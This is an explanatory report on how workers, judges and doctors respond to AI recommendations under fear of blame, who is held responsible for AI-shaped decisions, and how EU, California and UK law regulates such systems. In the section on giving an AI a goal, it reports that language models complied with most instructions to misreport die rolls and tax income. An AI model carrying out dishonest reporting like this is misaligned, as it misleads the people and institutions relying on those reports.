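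If she is 60% sure of her own roster on each of 100 Saturdays but always accepts the agent's, the store gets the right roster 40 times instead of 60. This is defensive compliance, in which she follows advice she believes is wrong because following it is safer for her. The chain's records would show that she accepted every roster, which head office could easily mistake for trust in the agent.

More generally, if the penalty for an error is *f* when she followed the AI and *g* when she overrode it, she overrides when *p* is above *g/(f + g)*. If she could be fired for a mistaken override, *g* might be nine times *f*, and she would have to be 90% sure the AI was wrong. If the original penalties were swapped, so that she lost two points for wrongly following the AI and one for wrongly overriding it, the threshold would fall to one-third. She would then override on Saturdays when she was only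 40% sure, and again get 40 out of 100 right instead of 60.

Blame also discourages different overrides than paperwork does. A manager who must fill out a form to override the AI does the same work whether she is right or wrong, so a long enough form deters her even when she is certain. A penalty for mistakes applies only if she is wrong, so it mainly deters managers who are unsure, including many whose overrides would do more good than harm.

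These penalties can be informal, and workers respond to the blame they expect, even if observers would in fact blame them less. The cancer nurse at UC Davis expected discipline if she wrongly overrode a sepsis alert. In other workplaces, relying on AI looks bad. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a researcher hired 450 freelancers on the online platform Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. The freelancers knew that a human-resources specialist would evaluate their work and that top performers could get better-paid contracts. The researcher varied at random whether the evaluator could see how much each worker relied on the AI. When the evaluator could see this, workers used the recommendations less and performed worse. They feared that relying on AI would signal a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

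### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The most careful field evidence comes from bail hearings. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that a judge's mistake is visible only if she releases a defendant who then misbehaves, which may push her to be harsh.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied what happened when Kentucky gave judges a recommendation on top of a risk rating they already had. Officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 using twelve yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. An officer then phoned a judge, who could hear the risk level but not the score. The judge decided within minutes whether to require money for release.

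A new state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 set release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, as the recommendation for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It set no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring method. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", which made this a very light comply-or-explain rule.

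Across about 131,000 cases, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The law also required police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the mix of cases comparable.

She then looked at defendants close to the cut-offs. A defendant who scores 13 is much like one who scores 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for the first. The table shows how much more often judges gave lenient bail just below each cut-off than just above it.

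| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk, where the recommendation stops | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk, where both sides get it | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points (not statistically significant) |

The 6.5-point gap existed before there were any recommendations, because the label changed from "moderate" to "high" at that score and more of the defendants above that score had felony convictions. Subtracting this gap leaves 6.2 points.

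Even this estimate may be slightly too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright used the lower cut-off to estimate how often judges had already considered it. The gap at that cut-off before the law was 80% of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges had used the risk level in about 80% of cases. The label at the upper cut-off could then be worth at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 points, so requiring judges to consider it added at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so that is an increase of 30% to 40%.

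The data cover less than three months before the law, so the estimates for that period are noisy. The headline figure is also lower than the 50% Albright reported in a March 2024 version.

### Was it blame?

Adding a recommendation to a risk level judges already knew changed their decisions, which suggests that recommendations did more than inform them about risk. Albright also checked people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, a group whose risk level judges would almost certainly have known already. Judges had given 66% of them lenient bail before the recommendation was introduced, and it raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

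Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge. She told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Her examples include New York judges who said in court that the law forced them to release people, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Critics objected partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

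This evidence is stronger against the idea that judges were responding to new information about risk than it is for the idea that they feared blame. Nobody measured what the judges feared, and some may have respected the legislature's wishes or chosen the option for which they didn't have to give a reason. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright now writes only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which is closer to what she can show.

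Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Mistakes carried more political risk near the election, while what judges knew about defendants presumably stayed the same. Still, detention is the safer choice for a judge seeking re-election with or without an algorithm, so the recommendation may not have caused all of the change.

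Protecting judges from blame was useful in Kentucky because the legislature wanted fewer people in jail. About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but only 32% of those who qualified got lenient bail before the law. A roster agent's recommendation could offset a similar fear of blame among managers. Suppose a manager expects three points of blame if a small crew leads to a queue out of the door and one point if a large crew stands idle. She will choose the small crew only if the chance of a shortage is below 25%. If the agent's recommendation reduces the blame for a shortage to one point, she will accept a chance of up to 50%, which is right if the two mistakes are equally bad for the chain. But if the recommendation removes all the blame for a shortage, she has no personal reason to reject a small crew, however busy she expects the day to be.

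### When an AI system should withhold its advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a model in which a recommendation both informs a person and changes the penalty for her mistakes. She incurs an ordinary penalty for any error and an extra penalty, Δ, if the error goes against the recommendation. If the ordinary penalty and Δ are both 1, she needs to be two-thirds sure the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it, as in the manager's case.

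Lawsuits and audits could make a mistake worse for someone who overrode the system, but so could people's own psychology. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and they may judge both relative to the system's recommendation. If so, some defensive compliance would remain even in a firm that never punished anyone for overriding.

Suppose that whether a Saturday will be busy depends on two numbers between 0 and 1, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The manager sees one and the agent sees the other, and the day is busy if they add up to at least 1. This example adapts one from McLaughlin and Spiess to a shop. If the agent recommends a large crew whenever its number is above 0.5 and a small one otherwise, and overstaffing and understaffing are equally bad, the error rates are as follows.

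| Extra cost of an error made against the advice | Agent always recommends | Agent stays silent when its number is in the middle third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Equal to the ordinary cost | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| So large that she always obeys | 25.0% | 13.9% |

Either of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, so a large enough penalty eliminates the benefit of combining what they know. A modest penalty does much less damage. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some other settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

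Silence helps partly because the manager can infer that the agent sees a close call, which is useful even if she isn't afraid of blame. She can also use her own information without going against anyone. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this second benefit can be enough by itself. If people treat a risk score as a recommendation, hiding scores near the borderline can improve decisions even though it withholds information.

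The model also implies that an AI shouldn't always recommend what it would do if it were in charge. Suppose understaffing costs three times as much as overstaffing. An AI deciding alone would choose the large crew whenever the risk of a busy day was above 25%, which in this example is 75% of the time. As an adviser, it should recommend the large crew only 50% of the time, because an even split gives the manager more information to combine with her own. If she is afraid to reject that recommendation in particular, the AI should make it even less often.

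The chain would find these results difficult to use because, unlike the designer in the model, it doesn't know the exact size of the extra cost or how the information divides between the person and the machine. The agent would also have to recognise a close call, and it can't do that when the call is close because of a school fair it has no information about. Leaving out the recommendation also doesn't help much if one roster still goes out by default, since the manager has to act against the system to stop it.

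### Giving an AI a goal instead of an instruction

People who set an AI system's goals may also find it easier to avoid responsibility, including in their own eyes. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent per spot. Always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, against an average of 35 cents for honesty. Some participants reported for themselves, and others told a machine how to report for them:

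- With explicit rules, they specified what the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of examples, which were honest, partly dishonest or always six.
- With a goal, they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

In the first experiment, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. When they delegated to AI, 75% were honest if they gave it explicit rules, 50% if they used training data and only 15% if they set a goal. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results. Köbis and colleagues suggest that someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from a lie without having to spell it out.

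In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules, and they were no more likely to ask this of a machine than of a human. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully in this die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. These models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the rates may not apply to a system a retailer would buy today. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each instruction reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty did.

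These experiments don't show how employees react to blame from a boss. Participants rolled the die in private, had no colleagues or managers, and kept the money themselves. They also controlled the machine's instructions, so they were more like the chain's head office than the store manager. A wage target is also a legitimate goal, unlike misreporting die rolls.

But the difference between 75% and 15% suggests a precaution for whoever holds the design right. Somebody at head office who would never write "leave one person alone in the stockroom" could still get that result by telling the agent to minimise wages. Before the agent goes live, the chain could require the team to give signed answers to questions such as whether one person may be left alone in the stockroom. That would make it harder to overlook what the goal implies, and would leave a record of who accepted it.

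### Making an override safe to use

A right to override has little effect if using it is personally risky. On the Saturday of the school fair, a correct override gained the chain $300 and a wrong one cost it $100, so the manager should override whenever she is more than 25% sure she is right. If she is penalized one point for wrongly following the advice and two for wrongly overriding it, she waits until she is 67% sure. If her confidence was equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, she would override on a third of such Saturdays instead of three-quarters, and the chain would earn about 31% less from her overrides.

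To match its own interests, the chain would have to penalise her three times as much for wrongly accepting this roster as for wrongly rejecting it. Most employers would probably find that strange, and it would be unfair if she couldn't have known the roster was bad. Removing both penalties would give her less reason to check anything. It makes more sense to judge her on what she knew on Thursday than on how Saturday went, and to use the same standard whether she accepted or overrode the roster. An area manager can ask "what did you know about the fair?" in both cases.

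A written policy may not be enough, whether or not the law also protects people who override. If 300 store managers hear that one of them lost her bonus over a rejected roster, they will probably believe that story over the policy. The chain could find out how much fear matters with a trial:

- In 100 randomly chosen stores, managers see the three rosters and the sales forecast, with the agent's recommendation.
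- In another 100, they see the same things without the recommendation.
- In the last 100, they see the recommendation along with a promise from head office that a reasoned override won't count against them, whatever happens on the day.

Comparing the stores with and without a recommendation would show how much the recommendation alone changes choices, much as in Kentucky. If managers override more often once they have the promise, fear was probably holding them back. The chain would still have to check whether the extra overrides were good decisions.

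## Who is held responsible when an AI-shaped decision goes wrong?

A store manager who worries about blame is guessing how other people will judge her. In the earlier example, all three of the agent's rosters had too few staff. She picked the least bad one, and a worker alone in the stockroom hurt his back. Scholars have given different accounts of who is responsible in cases like this, and recent experiments have tested whom people blame.

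### Three accounts of the same injury

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. People have traditionally held its manufacturer or operator responsible. But if the machine learns, neither can predict everything it will do, and Matthias thought it wrong to blame them for behaviour they couldn't predict. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

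In 1980, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. At the chain, the injury may have needed a wage target from head office, an update from the supplier, a sales forecast that was too low and a click from the manager. If changing any one of these would have prevented the injury, everyone involved can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without the others, even though their own part was also necessary.

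*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in a summary of her work that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. The store manager is the obvious candidate to take the blame, because her name is on the roster.

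Elish's account is compatible with both of the others because she describes who gets the blame, while Matthias and Thompson ask who deserves it. The manager could lose her bonus when nobody deserves blame, or when a dozen people do. Matthias and Thompson are harder to reconcile, because several people have some control over the outcome in Thompson's problem of many hands, while nobody has enough control to deserve blame in Matthias's responsibility gap.

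Which of them is right about the injury depends on what people could have foreseen. If head office set no minimum crew and told the agent to minimise wages, somebody was bound to end up alone in the stockroom, and several people could have prevented it. The case would be closer to a responsibility gap if the agent had passed every test for two years and then, for no reason anyone could find, started counting workers at lunch as present.

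The main reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each case of it. Suppose tests show that the agent leaves someone alone in one roster out of 1,000. Nobody can predict which stores this will happen in, but head office should expect it about 16 times a year across 15,600 Saturday rosters. People who decide to use the agent anyway, without a check that blocks such rosters, know enough to answer for that decision. If they never tested the agent, they can answer for that instead.

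This reply works well for the roster agent, because the harm is easy to imagine and ordinary software can prevent it, but less well for harms nobody had thought of. It also doesn't settle which people took the risk, so the responsibility gap often turns into a problem of many hands. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, which suggests he had come to see it as partly a problem of power.

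Even where nobody deserves blame, the chain can still make somebody accountable by deciding in advance who has to explain what happened.

### Sharing blame with an AI teammate

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people blame an employee more for a team's mistake if her teammate is an AI. They ran four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was always human, either the participant or somebody else, and the other was randomly assigned to be an AI system or a human.

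An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but the researchers didn't say which member had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average share they gave to the employee.

| Experiment and mistake | Employee | Share with an AI teammate | Share with a human teammate | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
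| 1: discrimination (302 people) | the participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: falsified financial information (602 people in both versions) | someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: loans that clients couldn't afford (296 people) | the participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: discrimination (601 people in both versions) | someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
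| 4: discrimination | the participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The employee's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate, and the effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified information. The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. (For falsified information, the paper's summary table gives 65.6 instead of 64.6, but its other statistics fit 64.6.)

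People took on this extra responsibility even when they were judging themselves. With an AI teammate, they gave themselves more than half of the responsibility in two of the three experiments, whereas with a human teammate they gave themselves less than half in all three, as one would expect if people prefer to blame a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people's belief that an AI has less freedom to act than a human does. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen the second answer to fit the first. The researchers found no sign that the effect came from feeling threatened by AI or from seeing the AI as mindless.

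The scale may explain part of the result. It offered no way to assign responsibility to the bank's management or the AI's supplier, so participants who thought software can't be responsible for anything had to assign all of it to the employee. The experiments therefore show that people prefer to blame the employee when the only alternative is the AI, but not that they would blame the employee ahead of the executives who bought the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't register their analysis plans in advance, and every scenario was about bank loans.

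They call the effect a positive side-effect of using AI because it could prevent responsibility gaps, but they warn that it may also lead to unfair blame. The warning seems more important, because participants had no evidence that the employee had done anything wrong. They held her responsible only because she was there, which is close to what Elish meant by a moral crumple zone.

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people rated an AI system and its user after a bad outcome. They gave the AI 78.4 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the outcome and had been better able to foresee it.

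These participants rated the AI and the user on separate scales, so they could blame both heavily, and the two averages add up to 123. The separate scales can't fully explain the difference from the bank scenarios, because the user's share of the total is only 36%, compared with the roughly 64% that observers gave to a bank employee with an AI teammate. A likelier reason is that participants thought the AI had done more to cause this outcome, whereas the bank scenarios did not indicate who had done what.

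The study also had no comparison group in which a second human replaced the AI. The user might have scored 45 in that case too, so the result doesn't show that the AI reduced her blame. Experiments with doctors are more informative because they compare the same mistake with and without an AI's support.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. The researchers analysed answers from 1,356 people, after excluding about a third of those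 who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) is a replication that used the same scenario with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The table groups the ratings by the dose the doctor in the scenario gave.

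| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

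In a 2020 study, a doctor's rating was 1.22 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose she gave, whether that dose was standard or high. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised her rating by 0.68 points. The AI's agreement therefore affected the rating more than following established medical practice did, even though the patient was harmed in every version.

In 2023, the AI's agreement raised American participants' ratings by 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier survey. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, so this doesn't prove that attitudes changed. But the effect was in the same direction in both, and the German doctors rated a high dose backed by the AI as highly as a standard dose backed by it. German adults cared less about what the AI recommended.

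A doctor is clearly safer from blame if she accepts an AI's recommendation to give the standard dose, but rejecting a recommendation to give a high dose doesn't protect her. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor who accepted the high-dose recommendation at 5.09 and one who gave the standard dose instead at 4.55. In the replication, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting the high dose about equally.

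Brown University researcher Michael Bernstein and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Some jurors heard nothing about AI. Others heard that an AI had also missed the abnormality or that it had found it, and some of them were also told how often the AI is wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors in each group who sided with the patient.

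| What jurors heard | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for missing the bleed when an AI had found it than when she had no AI. If the AI had missed it too, that made little difference unless jurors knew that the AI was rarely wrong about the scans it cleared, in which case they judged her less harshly. This is the clearest evidence here that an AI can dilute blame, though even this effect was smaller in the cancer case. Each group had only about 130 people, so any one percentage could easily be off by eight or nine points.

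The two error rates probably helped the radiologist for different reasons. Ignoring an alarm looks less careless if half of the AI's alarms are false. When an AI that almost never misses a bleed has missed this one, the bleed was presumably hard to see. Bernstein's own explanation is that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that any error rate corrects this.

His team then tested whether a radiologist could protect herself by working differently. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the March 2026 experiment, in which 282 people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, she read it once without the AI and again with it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to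 reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (53%) in the second.

Jurors may have been impressed that she formed her own view first, or simply that she looked twice, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading twice would help if the AI had missed the bleed too. Still, a store manager could easily make a similar record by writing down how many people she wants on Saturday before opening the agent's rosters. If the area manager later asked why she rejected all three, she could show that she had a reason before she saw them.

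These studies support the expectation of the nurse, the judges and the managers in earlier sections that they would face worse consequences for a mistake made against the AI's advice than for one made following it. They don't show how often this happens, because every participant judged a case in which a patient had already come to harm. The participants also decided alone from a short description, without hearing from competing experts or discussing the case as a real jury would. The researchers didn't ask whether the hospital or the AI's supplier should share the blame. What a court could order any party to pay also depends on the law.

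### Workers who answer for the system

Workers are usually held accountable through small explanations to customers, colleagues and bosses, not through lawsuits. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States about the AI systems they used in their jobs. The paper describes an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for outcomes that an AI system partly or fully decided.

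| Role of the AI | Who described it | What the AI did | What the worker answered for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | six doctors | suggested diagnoses or flagged problems | her own decision |
| Arbiter | five bank staff | approved or refused loans | the AI's decision, when customers asked about it |
| Manager | two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst | assigned work, or made recommendations that everyone was expected to follow | any departure from what the AI chose |

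The mismatch between who decided and who had to explain was clearest at the banks. Customers who were refused a loan wanted to know why, and staff usually couldn't tell them. "Even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it," one banker said. A loan officer said he could only apologise when one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan and the other didn't.

Two branch managers also sometimes thought the system was wrong. For example, it might count a bankruptcy against a customer without accounting for the medical emergency or natural disaster that had caused it. The managers had few ways to add this information or change the result. The bank staff wanted to know which facts had led to a refusal and what the customer could change to get a different answer.

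Where the AI acted as a manager, workers had to justify disagreeing with it but not agreeing. The recruiting director could reject the candidate the system recommended, but said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At the chain, somebody visited every week to check that staff were following the system. One crew member said they would comply for a while after being told off, then go back to doing what they wanted.

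The same crew member wondered why one colleague was always at the bar. He suspected that the system gave the best stations to the fastest workers, but he couldn't check. Explaining a single shift wouldn't have answered his question, which was about a pattern over many shifts. The supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else". Both could be right, since people may need to follow the same plan and still deserve to know how the system makes it.

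Whether software is an assistant or a manager depends on how people treat its advice. The recruiting system only made recommendations, as the doctors' systems did, but Lee and colleagues classed it as a manager because the organisation expected people to follow it. It would have been an assistant if the recruiting director's colleagues had stopped asking him to defend his disagreements with it. The radiology experiments suggest that an assistant can also come to be treated as a manager. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that humans "make the final call", but jurors may treat the AI's warning as something she had to obey once it turns out to be right.

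Lee and colleagues interviewed sixteen people, which is enough to show that these situations exist but not how common they are. Almost everyone in each role came from the same line of work, so some of the differences between roles may have more to do with medicine, banking and management than with the AI's place in the decision. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and workplace flyers, and didn't interview customers or the people who chose the systems. They published another part of the same sessions in 2024, so the interviews are at least two years old. Several of the systems were automated loan or scheduling software, not today's AI agents.

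The roster agent would put the store manager in two of these positions at once. She has to justify to head office any roster she rejects, and when a cashier asks why he has closed the store four Saturdays in a row, she has to explain a pattern she didn't choose. With the earlier figures, her own judgement determines 20% of the rosters she signs, or about 10 of the year's 52 Saturdays. If the area manager holds her equally accountable for all 52, she answers for about 42 that the agent decided or that repeated the week before.

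That doesn't always excuse her, since she may have ignored a safe roster on the screen. Before blaming her for the stockroom injury, the area manager should find out whether any of the three rosters was safe, whether she had time to check them and whether she could have entered her own. If the answer to all three is no, the area manager should instead question the people who set up the agent.

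## What does the law require of employers, suppliers and workers?

Suppose the retail chain advertises for a new store manager and gets 500 applications. An AI system from an outside supplier scores them all and shows a recruiter the top five. She interviews all five and hires one. She makes a real choice among them, but a law that regulates only this final decision would not protect the other 495 applicants, who lost their chance before anyone read their applications.

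The table shows where six sets of rules stood in early December 2026 and how far each would reach in this case.

| Rules | Status | Leaving 495 people off the list | Choosing among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law on automated decisions | in force | probably covered | not covered if the recruiter really chooses |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | apply to hiring from 2 December 2027 | covered | covered |
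| EU directive on platform work | four of 27 countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 | covered if the employer is a platform | covered if the employer is a platform |
| California's law on automated firing | applies from 1 July 2027 | not covered | not covered |
| US discrimination law | in force | covered, but the supplier's liability is undecided | covered |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | in force for financial firms | only if the firm breaks a financial rule | only if the firm breaks a financial rule |

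### When a human has to decide

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the example of online recruiting without any human intervention. Adding one human choice at the end may not be enough for an employer to avoid the rule.

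The SCHUFA judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) makes that assumption risky. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described the method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

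The CJEU ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant then couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which produced the score, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

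In the hiring example, all 495 applicants the system leaves off the shortlist are rejected. The five on it each have a one in five chance of the job, so the system doesn't settle which of them is hired. If the court's reasoning carries over from loans to jobs, as seems likely, the automated decision is leaving someone off the list, and the human decision is choosing among the five.

A legal commentary from Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the outcome in SCHUFA depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. An employer whose recruiter often looked beyond the list and hired from outside it would therefore have a better defence. Reading the other 495 applications at three minutes each would take her about 25 hours. She could read a random 50 instead, leaving 445 unread, but the judgment doesn't settle whether a sample is enough.

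The judgment also concerned two separate companies, a credit agency that produced the score and a lender that made the decision. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the judgment puts the duty to comply on the credit agency as well as the lender. If the chain sets the criteria and runs the scoring for its own vacancies, it can hardly shift responsibility to another company, and the exclusion of the 495 looks like its own automated decision even without the SCHUFA judgment.

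Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. That argument is much weaker for 500 applications that would take 25 hours to read. Consent is doubtful too, because an applicant who has to agree in order to be considered isn't choosing very freely.

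Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the employer must let applicants give their view, contest the result and have a person review it. The applicant in sixth place could ask for this only if she found out that software had rejected her.

The same reasoning applies less clearly to the roster agent. If none of the three rosters gives a cashier his Saturday shift, he loses it before the manager chooses. Losing one shift probably doesn't affect him as seriously as being refused a loan, but losing his Saturday shifts for a year might.

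Two newer laws require a human decision in narrower circumstances. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's contract or account, or any decision that harms them equally. California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to the bill record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

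According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the Californian law requires a person to corroborate a system's output if an employer relies "primarily" on it to fire or discipline someone. The person must use the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If they can't corroborate the output, or find it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

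But the law applies only once the employer has identified someone to discipline. Suppose software flags three of the chain's 300 store managers for poor performance and an area manager disciplines one of them. The area manager would have to corroborate what the system reported about that person. The rule wouldn't require her to find out why the software picked those three, or whether it overlooked worse cases.

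Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and so would have applied to both the shortlist and the rosters. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use harmless tools, as ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports. An earlier draft of the 2026 bill would also have let workers sue, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, on top of any other relief, so 100 unlawful dismissals at one violation each would bring a penalty of $50,000. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

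### Who the directive covers, and where

The Platform Work Directive regulates the design of options more closely than the other rules here, but few employers have to follow it yet. It applies to businesses that provide a service at a customer's request and at least partly online, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Uber and Deliveroo are obvious examples. The chain's shops would fall outside this definition, but a home-delivery app might fall within it if the chain ran one. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies wrongly think the rules apply only to delivery and transport apps.

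Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four did so, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), published the next day. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

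The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so in countries that haven't put it into national law, a courier generally can't enforce it against a private company. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but that is slow. In 2025, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a different directive, on whistleblowers.

### Who must be able to overrule the system

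The EU AI Act treats software as high-risk if employers use it to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, or make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A supplier can claim an exemption for a system that only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. Scoring applicants on their personal histories is profiling, so the supplier of the shortlisting system couldn't claim this exemption.

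A roster agent is harder to classify. The Act covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, so it would cover an agent that gives the best shifts to the fastest cashiers. It may not cover one that uses only workers' availability and a sales forecast.

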